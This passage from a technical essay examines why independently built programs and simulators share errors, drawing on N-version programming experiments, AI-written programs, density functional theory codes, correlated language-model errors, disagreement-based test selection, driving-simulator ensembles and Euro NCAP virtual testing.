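Distance between the programmers did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, and about half of these involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it fail in borderline cases. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees as well.

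*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the same programs, found that seemingly different mistakes also produced failures on the same inputs, because some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the calculation. For instance, three points that lie almost on a line could cause errors in both a routine that calculates an angle and a routine that fits a circle. Comparing the source code of two programs that often fail together might therefore reveal no common mistake.

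The count of 1,255 is also a minimum, because the comparison would have missed any mistake that the reference program shared with all 27 others.

### Would better methods have helped?

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped introduce the idea of running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote, objected to these conclusions, as did three of his former students. They argued that the task was too small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' methods too casual, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

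Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The failure rate was 27% in one of the critics' experiments, though its test cases may have been unusually hard. The critics' main example was a flight-control program of about 1,300 lines, while the students' programs averaged 554 lines. Both sizes are small by industrial standards.

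The critics' best evidence came from that flight-control experiment, in which six teams each wrote a version of the program. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before the final acceptance tests, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make versions fail together, and that the critics had not reported how often the versions did so. They also noted that the specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ.

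Testing after acceptance found five more faults in the flight-control programs, two of them identical. The numbers are very small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's 1986 suspicion that testing may remove mistakes unique to one program more easily than shared ones. People who write tests are likely to overlook the same special cases as people who write programs.

A NASA study gives some support to both sides. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team. It ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that they did not fail independently. But *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also describes an experiment with 20 programs, found that fewer than 12% of 61 faults were correlated between versions. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones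 came from ambiguities in the specification. Careful testing can therefore remove many shared mistakes, but it is less likely to help when the specification is unclear.

Using several versions did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed about 700 times per million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once.

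### The same problem, forty years later

AI systems can now write many versions of a program at little cost, so researchers have repeated these experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding agents running 23 language models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations of model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The table compares these 48 programs with the students' programs. The predictions for voting are calculated from the individual failure rates.

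| Result on one million inputs | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, vote among three | about 40 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | 0.3 |

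The agents' programs were individually better than the students', but voting helped them less. Voting cut the students' failures to about one seventeenth and the agents' to one third.

The main reason is a single mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them.

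The published counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake. That many programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18, enough for a shared mistake to win the vote. That is close to the 5,452 groups that failed at least once. No group failed more than 419 times, although the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting therefore removed all the errors unique to that program, but not the shared mistake about the circle.

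Changing the agent or the language made little difference to how often two programs failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) written by the same agent, 87 of 158 pairs (55%) written by different agents, and 81 of 146 pairs (55%) written in different languages.

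Ron and colleagues see the threefold reduction as strong evidence that voting among AI-written programs is useful, which is true for programs that receive random inputs. But when a search optimizes designs against a set of simulators, the 419 remaining failures matter more than the average, because most of them probably involve one kind of triangle, and the search could learn to produce that kind.

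The anti-missile program is only one task, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed. Twelve language models wrote programs for these problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then compared single programs with majority votes. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

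Single programs were correct 88% of the time, votes among three programs 90%, and votes among five 91%. If the programs had failed independently, votes among five would have been correct about 95% of the time, so voting achieved only 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain.

Programs written by different models tended to fail on the same tests, even though their code looked different. On a scale where 1 means identical, C++ programs had an average similarity of 0.76 when the same model wrote them and 0.55 when different models did. The style of prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

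Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the joint failures of two programs were above the chance level, and got an average of 2.04 for ordinary tests and 3.39 for edge cases. Part of this increase arises because the measure grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases. Converted to ordinary correlations, the figures are roughly 0.7 and just under 0.8. Even this modest increase matters because optimizers often end up at the limits of the allowed range, as the searches did in Yeh's power-module study.

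These models were older and smaller than the best models of 2026, so the exact figures will soon be out of date. An engineer who asks several AI models to write "independent" simulators should still expect the simulators to share mistakes until tests on that task show otherwise.

### The same equations

A perfect programmer would write a contest program that gives the right answer. A simulator without bugs can still be wrong because it also contains deliberate approximations, and simulators that use the same approximations can share the resulting errors. Density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the properties of molecules and crystals from quantum physics, shows how large these shared errors can be.

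Tracking every electron in a crystal separately takes too much computation, so density functional theory (DFT) uses the density of electrons at each point instead. This is exact in principle, but one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact formula, and users must choose an approximation. A popular one is PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof. Once a user has chosen PBE, the mathematical problem is fixed, and every DFT program, or code, should give the same answer.

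A group of 69 code developers and expert users checked whether they do. Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 codes, run with 40 different numerical methods, on crystals of 71 elements. For each crystal, a code calculated the energy at several volumes up to 6% above and below the volume at which the crystal is stable. For codes a and b, they then calculated

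Δ = √(average over V of (E_a(V) − E_b(V))²)

where E_a(V) and E_b(V) are the energies per atom that the two codes give at volume V, after lining up the lowest points of the two curves.

The most detailed codes, which treat all the electrons explicitly, differed from each other by an average of at most 1 millielectronvolt per atom across the 71 crystals. That corresponds to an average volume difference of 0.38%. Good measurements of copper, silver and gold by different laboratories differ by about as much. Agreement had improved over the years. One faster code differed from the detailed codes by an average of 6.5 millielectronvolts with its 1998 settings, but only 0.7 with its 2015 settings.

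In a test on osmium, three codes with nearly identical settings agreed to within 0.04 millielectronvolts. A fourth differed from them by about 0.2 millielectronvolts, partly because it used a different approximation for the effects of relativity on fast-moving electrons. The comparison exposed this difference in the physics but could not show which approximation was more accurate.

Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, extended the comparison to 960 crystals, ten for each of 96 elements. The volumes from two detailed codes, FLEUR and WIEN2k, differed by less than 0.3% for all but five crystals. Bosoni and colleagues stress that this tests precision (how closely a code reproduces the ideal PBE result), not accuracy (how closely PBE matches experiments).

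An earlier review, *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions* (Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues, 2012), compared PBE results with measurements on crystals of the elements. Even after excluding groups of elements that PBE describes badly, it found that PBE's volumes were 3.6% too large on average and its bulk moduli, which measure resistance to compression, were 4.9% too small. PBE makes the bonds between atoms slightly too weak, and every code that uses it shares this error. The differences between the codes in the review were about ten times smaller than the typical gap between PBE and experiment.

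An error of exactly 3.6% for every crystal would not change which one has the largest volume. But after correcting for the average error, the review still found a typical mismatch of 1.1 cubic ångströms per atom, which varies from crystal to crystal. In the 2016 comparison, the volumes from the most detailed codes differed by an average of about 0.14 cubic ångströms. If the codes share all their error except these small differences, the correlation ρ between their errors is above 0.98. The formula for the effective number of simulators then gives only about 1.02 independent simulators, even for an unlimited number of PBE codes. This is a rough estimate, since some of the 1.1 may be measurement error, but a more careful one would hardly change the conclusion.

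The shared error is much larger for some materials. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, but the layers in graphite are held together by weak forces that PBE leaves out. After the average correction, the review's calculated volume was within 2% of the measured value for diamond but off by 39% for graphite. If an optimizer searched for low-density crystals and scored them with ten different PBE codes, all ten would greatly underestimate the density of layered crystals like graphite.

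### Reducing a shared error

Once people have measured a shared error against experiments, they can partly correct it. The 2012 review by Lejaeghere and colleagues tested such a correction on 31 compounds that had not been used to estimate it. Before the correction, the measured volume lay outside the predicted range for seven compounds, and PBE's volume was too large for all seven. Reducing all the predicted volumes by 3.6% left only two compounds outside the range, sodium fluoride and sodium chloride, and cut the average error from 0.78 to 0.40 cubic ångströms per atom. Ionic bonds hold these two compounds together. Such bonds do not occur in crystals of a single element, so the data used to estimate the correction contained no examples of them.

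The other option is to change the approximation. PBE is off by about 0.25 electronvolts per atom for the formation energy, the energy released when elements combine into a compound, according to *Semi-Local Exchange-Correlation Approximations in Density Functional Theory* (2026). A variant called PBEfe keeps the same mathematical form but has constants fitted to 94 formation energies. On a test set of 137 compounds, it cut the average error from 0.248 to 0.125 electronvolts. PBE's error is about 250 times the 1 millielectronvolt by which the best codes differ. The two figures describe different properties, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows that agreement between codes is little evidence that their results are accurate.

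Newer approximations with a different form can also help. *Lattice dynamics and structural phase stability of group-IV elemental solids* (2026) calculated the spacing between atoms in carbon, silicon, germanium and tin, all in the diamond structure. PBE overestimated the spacing, most severely for germanium and tin, which it wrongly treats as metals. Two newer approximations, SCAN and r²SCAN, came closer to the measured values. An engineer who can run only two DFT calculations on a candidate material would therefore usually learn more about its real properties by using two approximations in one code than by using the same approximation in two codes.

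### The same training data

Learned simulators don't share equations in this sense, but they may share training data. Shared errors are easiest to measure in language models, because many companies have trained them separately and they have all answered the same public test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They often did, especially if they were related. But two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, also chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

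More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes. In the programming tests, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. These findings can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Strong models may fail on the same question less often than weak ones but, when they do, be more likely to give the same wrong answer. An identical wrong answer is the worst case for someone who relies on agreement as a sign of correctness, because nothing draws attention to the error.

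*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, so the three together would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar internal designs as possible reasons.

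Those correlations probably overstate how many mistakes the models share. The error in this study is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose two models both give an event a 70% chance, and 70% is correct. If the event happens, both have an error of −0.3, and if it doesn't, both have an error of +0.7. Their errors match perfectly, even though neither model made a mistake. Noisy physical measurements can inflate the apparent shared error in the same way.

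The two kinds of sharing can also combine. Many learned simulators of materials are trained on PBE calculations, so they all learn to reproduce PBE's weak bonds, even if their neural networks are quite different.

### Checking what two simulators have in common

Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system that was supposed to have two spares. To prevent such failures, engineers who build critical hardware don't just design parts separately, but also look for causes that could make several parts fail at once and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. Knight and Leveson suggest that software might need something equivalent.

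Such an audit of two simulators can begin with six things they may share. The table lists these for FLEUR and WIEN2k, using details that Bosoni and colleagues give about their comparison.

| What to compare | FLEUR and WIEN2k | Errors that agreement could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Both use PBE and ignore magnetism | Bonds that are too weak, wrong results for magnetic crystals |
| Code | Separate programs, closely related numerical methods | Weaknesses of that family of methods |
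| Input data | Same crystal structures and same key numerical settings | A badly chosen setting |
| Calibration tests | Compared with each other, not with experiments | Any error that both codes make |
| Developers and operators | Independent codes, but one project ran both with shared automation | A mistake in the automation |
| Operating conditions | Perfect cubic crystals | Effects of defects or distorted shapes |

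Two codes that share input data can agree closely even when that input makes both results inaccurate. Bosoni and colleagues required both codes to sample the possible states of the electrons on the same grid so that the comparison would be fair. For RbO₃, a compound of rubidium and oxygen, the two codes' volumes differed by only 0.34%. When the researchers reran WIEN2k, one of the two codes, on a finer grid, its volume for that compound changed by 3.7%. The change was below 0.07% for nearly all the other crystals, so the grid was a good choice in general, but comparing the two codes did not reveal the exception.

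Two simulators with different names, built at different institutions, can still share code. Climate-modelling centres, for example, often adopt an ocean or atmosphere component from another centre. An audit of their independence therefore has to compare the simulators' components, libraries and tables of material properties.

Calibration can make simulators more alike. If two teams adjust their simulators until both match the same ten experiments, both simulators will be accurate near those experiments, but neither team will have corrected errors that appear only elsewhere. Knight and Leveson avoided a similar effect by giving each program its own acceptance tests. Simulator teams could divide the available experiments between them, though each would then have fewer to calibrate with.

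Few engineers can make two simulators different in all six respects. To decide what to change first, it makes sense to ask, for each item the simulators share, which bad designs would score well if that item were wrong and whether the optimizer could reach them. In the search for low-density crystals, the priority is PBE's missing forces between layers, so adding those forces to one simulator would help more than writing a new code. For the power module in Yeh's study, the priority would have been creep in the solder.

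The audit can still miss some causes of joint failure, since Brilliant and colleagues found programs that failed together because of different mistakes. Engineers therefore also need to count joint failures directly. The test cases should include designs at the edges of the allowed range, because random cases seldom fall there.

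## Searching for designs on which simulators disagree

Two simulators usually agree about ordinary designs, so an engineer who compares them on random cases may need many runs to find one that separates them. A second search can look for such designs directly. If s₁(x) and s₂(x) are the two simulators' scores for design x, the search looks for

max over x in P of |s₁(x) − s₂(x)|

Here P is the set of designs that the optimizer could plausibly propose. Engineers then inspect the designs with the largest differences, or build and test them.

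When two simulators give very different scores for the same design, at least one of them has a large error. If their scores for a bracket differ by 20 kilonewtons, for example, at least one is wrong by 10 or more, whatever load the bracket really carries. Both can still be wrong when they agree, because they may share an error.

Without the restriction to P, the search would mostly return absurd designs. Simulators tend to disagree most about designs their developers never considered, such as a bracket made of foil. Suppose one bracket scores 3 and 23 kilonewtons in the two simulators, and another scores 61 and 49. The simulators disagree more about the first bracket, but no optimizer for strength would choose it. The second could easily win a search that relies on the simulator that gave it 61.

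An engineer can define P by the optimizer's limits on size and shape, plus a minimum score in at least one simulator. If the optimizer uses only simulator 1, it also makes sense to maximize s₁(x) − s₂(x) rather than its absolute value, because the optimizer will seldom select designs that simulator 1 scores too low. Limiting P to designs like those the optimizer has already proposed would be too strict, since a longer search may find designs unlike them.

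### Experiments that separate rival models

Statisticians and chemical engineers have chosen experiments in this way since the 1960s. They often have several models that fit the existing data and can make only a few more measurements. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) reviews the main rules for choosing those measurements. The oldest, which Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965, is to run the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most.

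For example, take two models of how a bracket's strength in kilonewtons depends on the height h of its rib in centimetres:

line: 30 + 8h

curve: 30 + 12h − h²

The models agree exactly at 0 and 4 cm, so tests at those heights cannot distinguish between them. Between 0 and 6 cm, they differ most at 6 cm, so Hunter and Reiner's rule would put the test there.

Box and Hill objected in 1967 that this rule ignores measurement noise and uncertainty about the models' constants. They proposed choosing the experiment by how much it could reveal about which model is right. Buzzi-Ferraris and colleagues later proposed a rule that, for two models and one measured quantity, reduces to choosing the experiment with the largest

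D = (2σ² + (f₁ − f₂)²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two models' predictions, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The variances σ₁² and σ₂² each equal σ² plus the variance due to uncertainty in the corresponding model's constants. The table assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 kilonewton, and its uncertainty column gives the standard deviation due to uncertainty in the constants.

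| Rib height (cm) | Line | Curve | Difference | Uncertainty of each prediction | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 46 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 62 | 62 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 70 | 65 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 78 | 66 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |

The best test is now at 2 cm. The difference at 6 cm is three times as large, but both predictions there are so uncertain that the result might fit either model. The rule also shows when to stop. According to *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018), if D is below 1 for every possible experiment with one measured quantity, the noise is too large to tell the models apart.

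Some disagreements disappear when an engineer adjusts a model's constants. Atkinson and Fedorov's T-optimal designs, from 1975, allow for this. They treat one model as true and choose a set of tests that the other model cannot fit well even with its best constants:

max over sets of tests of [min over constants θ of the average of (f_true(x) − f_rival(x, θ))²]

Suppose the curve is true and the line's starting point and slope can both change. Tests at only two heights then can't tell the two models apart, because a line can pass through any two points. The best plan puts a quarter of the tests at 0 cm, half at 3 cm and a quarter at 6 cm. The best-fitting line is then 34.5 + 6h, which misses the curve by 4.5 kilonewtons at all three heights. Adjusting the line's constants therefore removes more than half of the original 12-kilonewton disagreement at 6 cm, and the rest comes from the form of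 the equations. The plan's weakness is that it depends on the constants of the supposedly true model, which the engineer has to guess in advance.

If recalibrating one simulator removes its disagreement with another on every design, the cause was probably a wrong constant. If the disagreement only moves to other designs, one of the simulators may be missing some physics.

Building the chosen design can also reveal an error that both models share. If the bracket with a 2 cm rib carries only 38 kilonewtons, both predictions are far too high. Box and Hill's method ranks the models against each other, so it would still favour the less inaccurate one. Buzzi-Ferraris and colleagues instead test each model against the data and discard any that fits too badly, even if that leaves none.

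### Differential testing

Software engineers developed a similar method called differential testing. They give the same input to several programs that should do the same job and investigate any mismatch. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, because a mismatch means at least one program is wrong. In the 1990s, for example, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation compared C compilers on automatically generated test programs.

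Simulators rarely give exactly the same number, so engineers must decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch. *RFW-W* (2026) compared four physics engines by dropping 2,257 virtual objects in each, from three heights and in five starting positions. An object passed if at least half of its drops met limits on how far it moved, turned and sank into other surfaces. All four engines produced the same pass-or-fail result for 80.77% of the objects, leaving about 434 to investigate. MuJoCo and Genesis agreed on 94.20%, while PyBullet and MuJoCo agreed on 87.55%. The engines all used the same estimated physical properties and collision shapes, so the comparison could not detect mistakes in those.

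High overall agreement between simulators can hide disagreement about failures. In the SimFusion driving tests by Sorokin and colleagues, for example, most of the matching verdicts were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both kinds of simulator.

### Robots that choose their own tests

Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, automated the whole cycle. One search looks for models that explain every test result so far. Another looks for the test on which the best of these models disagree most. The program runs that test on the real system, adds the result to the data and starts again.

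In one experiment, the hidden systems were abstract machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. For 21 of 30 machines, the method found a perfect model with fewer tests than two comparison methods needed. For the other nine, there was no significant difference. Choosing tests by disagreement was especially useful for machines that give nearly every string the same answer, because strings on which the models disagree produce the rare answer more often than random strings do. An engineer looking for rare simulator errors has a similar problem, since random designs seldom reveal them.

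In 2006 the same researchers and a colleague tried the method on a real four-legged robot with eight motorized joints. The robot had no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and built 15 candidate models of itself that matched the data. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and performed it. After 16 movements, it used the most accurate model to plan how to walk.

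The researchers compared this with two methods that used 16 random movements. One updated the models after each movement, and the other built them only at the end. Each method had 30 runs before the robot was damaged and 30 after it lost part of a leg.

| Result | Chosen by disagreement | Random, updated each time | Random, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body layout | 13 | 8 | 7 |
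| Average model error (cm) | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Average error in damaged leg's length (cm) | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The difference between 13 and 8 successes could be chance, but the improvement for the damaged leg is clear. Every method used 16 movements, so choosing movements by disagreement produced better models from the same number of trials. The experiment did not measure how many fewer trials the method needs to produce an equally good model. Learning to walk by trial and error on a physical robot takes hundreds or thousands of trials, but much of the reduction from that number comes from having a model at all.

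The 2005 paper reports that Bongard and Lipson restored movement to damaged robots in about ten trials, compared with 400 in an experiment by Mahdavi and Bentley, who continued the search on a physical robot. But Bongard and Lipson's damaged robots were themselves simulated. The reduction also did not come from testing movements on which the models disagreed, because the program chose the movements predicted to carry the robot furthest.

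The program has to keep a varied set of models, because models that are too similar hardly disagree about anything. Another problem is that the test with the most disagreement can be so difficult that none of the models can explain the result. In later work, the researchers set such tests aside until the models had improved.

### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a minimal scene, a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. Five numbers described each scenario: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. In each simulator, a search produced 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or near miss. The warning system failed to detect the pedestrian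 in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

These totals are almost equal, but the simulators often disagreed about individual scenarios. When Borg and colleagues ran the 229 PreScan failures in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 (34%) were still failures, whereas 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures (90%) were still failures in PreScan. The verdict changed, to or from failure, for 189 of the 400 PreScan scenarios and 24 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC ones. An engineer who had searched only in Pro-SiVIC would have thought that the simulators agreed well, so it is worth starting a search for disagreements from each simulator in turn.

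The failures also depended mostly on the car's speed in PreScan, whereas in Pro-SiVIC they depended mostly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern common to both simulators was that the system failed in every scenario in which the car was going at 72 km/h or more.

### Digital siblings

If two simulators disagree this often, engineers may want to report only the failures that both predict. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested this idea, which they call digital siblings, on neural networks that steer a car along a lane from camera images. They searched for difficult roads separately in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, then ran every road in both. They grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their turns and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group, so a group's combined rate is high only if the car often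 fails in both.

They compared these predictions with results from a digital twin, a simulator built to match one particular vehicle, in this case a real electric car at 1:16 scale. The six test cases covered three networks, each with two kinds of image. In four cases, the combined failure rates correlated better with the twin's than either simulator's did alone. For one network, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. For another, BeamNG alone did slightly better than the combination, with 0.73 against 0.70.

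The benefit may arise partly because BeamNG and Udacity differ from the twin in opposite directions. For at least one network, steering errors were smaller in BeamNG than in the twin, and larger in Udacity.

Multiplying the simulators' failure rates removes disagreements from the results. On one group of roads with three turns, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the combined failure rate was zero. The car drove these roads successfully in the twin, so ignoring Udacity was right in this case. But the same rule would hide a real failure that only one simulator predicted. Multiplying is the opposite of the unanimous pass, because the car passes if it never fails in even one of the simulators.

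The twin is also a simulator, and Biagiola and colleagues did not drive these roads with the physical car. An earlier study found that the steering of three networks was statistically indistinguishable between the twin and the real car.

### MultiSim: disagreement as noise or as a clue

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a method that compares the simulators during the search instead of afterwards. MultiSim tests each road in two simulators and looks for roads on which the car strays far from the centre of the lane in both. It also minimizes the difference between the two distances, whereas a search for disagreements would maximize it.

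The tests used the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Donkey had been the twin in the digital siblings study. Sorokin and colleagues called a failure valid if the car also failed all five runs in each simulator that the search had not used. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

"Valid" here means that the car failed in all three simulators, not that it would fail on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, warns that the reported benefits of using several simulators do not show that when simulators agree with each other, they also agree with physical results.

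Part of MultiSim's advantage follows from its design, because it had already removed roads on which the car failed in only one of its two simulators. The result also depended heavily on which two simulators it used. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid, but with BeamNG and Udacity only 55% were. Sorokin and colleagues observed that the car steers less sharply in Udacity, which probably makes it fail on roads that it can handle elsewhere. If so, Udacity would confirm most failures found in the other two simulators, which may partly explain the 99%. MultiSim's best pair found about as many valid failures as a search in Udacity alone, but produced fewer invalid ones.

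MultiSim treats disagreement as noise because its users want to find faults in the driving software. Someone looking for faults in the simulators would want the roads it avoids. Sorokin and colleagues also ran a version that maximizes the difference between simulators, to collect examples for a program that predicts disagreements. The best such program, trained on 572 disagreements and 580 agreements, was right 83% of the time.

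Individual disagreements showed that when a road segment shorter than 15 metres came before a left turn, the car in BeamNG sometimes cut into the left lane, while the car in Donkey stayed in its own. Both simulators used the same driving software, so the cause must lie in how they draw the road, move the car or exchange data with the software. An engineer can check each of these in turn.

Many of the predicted disagreements were on roads between those where the car clearly passes and those where it clearly fails. The study counted it as a failure if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the lane's centre. If the car strays 2.1 metres in one simulator and 2.3 in the other, the verdicts differ even though the distances are nearly equal. If it strays 0.2 metres in one and 2.1 in the other, the verdicts match despite the large difference. A search for simulator errors should therefore compare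 scores, such as these distances, instead of verdicts.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

A disagreement between two simulators does not show which one is wrong, and both may be. A majority among three does not show this either, because the two that agree may share an error.

An engineer can first run each simulator again, because some driving simulators give different results for the same scenario from one run to the next. The engineer can then use smaller time steps or a finer grid. If the disagreement shrinks, the cause was numerical.

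Comparing intermediate results can narrow the search further. Borg and colleagues did this for the Pro-SiVIC scenarios they reran in PreScan. The pedestrian's smallest distance from the warning zone in front of the car differed by at most a metre between the simulators in 87% of the scenarios, but the shortest predicted time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. That time depends on whether a simulated sensor detects the pedestrian, so the sensors are one likely cause. In other scenarios, the car and the pedestrian moved differently.

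The fault may lie outside both simulators. In Borg and colleagues' set-up, the warning system processed messages from Pro-SiVIC too slowly and missed about a fifth of them. To keep this from affecting their comparison, they ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

If these steps do not reveal the cause, a physical test can show which prediction is more accurate. Even a rough measurement will usually be enough for a disagreement of 20 kilonewtons.

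### Choosing tests by disagreement or at random

Physical tests are expensive, so it matters whether choosing them by disagreement works better than choosing them at random. The four-legged robot is evidence that it can. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no such benefit when training reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. They built an ensemble by training several copies of one language model, each with a new final layer and a different sample of the data. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and obtained the human verdict on the pair the copies disagreed about most. After 4,096 verdicts, the reward models were not significantly more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs.

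To find out why, Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment in which they knew the right answers exactly. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because all started from the same language model. Disagreement was an even poorer guide among Flynn's slightly altered genetic-circuit simulators, and Flynn's algorithms for choosing which simulator to run also gained little.

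Gleave and Irving cite a more positive result from an earlier study by Christiano and colleagues, in which choosing by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested. Gleave and Irving's own test may also understate the benefit, because it chose among existing pairs of summaries, and a search that creates new cases could find much larger disagreements.

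The four-legged robot's models differed in how the body fitted together, and the correct layout was among the possibilities. Gleave and Irving's copies differed far less. This suggests that disagreement is most useful when the simulators contain different physics and at least one of them is roughly right about the design. Engineers seldom know whether these conditions hold. They can hedge by testing some of the designs on which the simulators disagree most and choosing the rest at random, which also gives them a chance of finding designs that every simulator overrates.

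## Random physical spot checks

Physical tests of randomly chosen cases can reveal errors that every simulator shares, and they also show how common such errors are. For this to work, the designer has to commit to the predictions before anyone knows which cases the checker will test. A case can be a design, or one design under one set of conditions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer gives the checker a prediction for every case and can no longer change any of them.
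2. The checker draws some of the cases at random.
3. The checker tests those cases physically and compares the results with the predictions.
4. The checker accepts the whole set of predictions, corrects it or rejects it.

Suppose a designer predicts that a bracket will hold under each of 100 loads, and is wrong about 40 of them. If the designer knows in advance which five loads the checker will test, they can test those five first and correct any wrong predictions. All five checks then succeed, although up to 40 wrong predictions remain. If the checker picks five loads at random after receiving the predictions, the chance that all five checks succeed is 7%.

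Even honest engineers who calibrate a simulator on five known loads will make it accurate for those loads and may leave it inaccurate for others. Checkers should choose the physical test cases at random rather than by judgement, because they may overlook the same special cases as the people who built the simulator.

### Emergency braking tests

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, rates the safety of new cars for buyers. To test automatic emergency braking, it drives a car towards a dummy vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Each scenario is a grid of cells that differ in factors such as the car's speed and the point of impact. The grids have too many cells to test them all on a track, so the car maker predicts the result for every cell and Euro NCAP tests a few.

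In many scenarios, the prediction is a colour based on the car's speed when it hits the target. In one motorcycle scenario at 60 km/h, green means no collision, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30 and red anything faster. A green cell earns full marks and a red one none.

Makers can base their predictions on simulations. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), published in March 2025 and in use since January 2026, sets out how:

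1. The maker compares its simulator with its own physical tests.
2. The maker simulates the scenarios and submits the predicted colours.
3. Euro NCAP draws cells at random. The maker supplies detailed simulation data for these cells, and Euro NCAP tests them physically.
4. Euro NCAP compares the two sets of results. If fewer than 75% of the tests in a cluster of similar scenarios meet the criteria, it rejects the simulations for that cluster.

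The table gives the largest differences that Euro NCAP accepts between simulation and test. It shows the start of braking or of a warning as the time left before the collision.

| Cluster | Start of braking | Start of warning | Impact speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or opposite direction | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s | 1 m left to target |
| Turning | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s | – |
| Crossing | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s | – |
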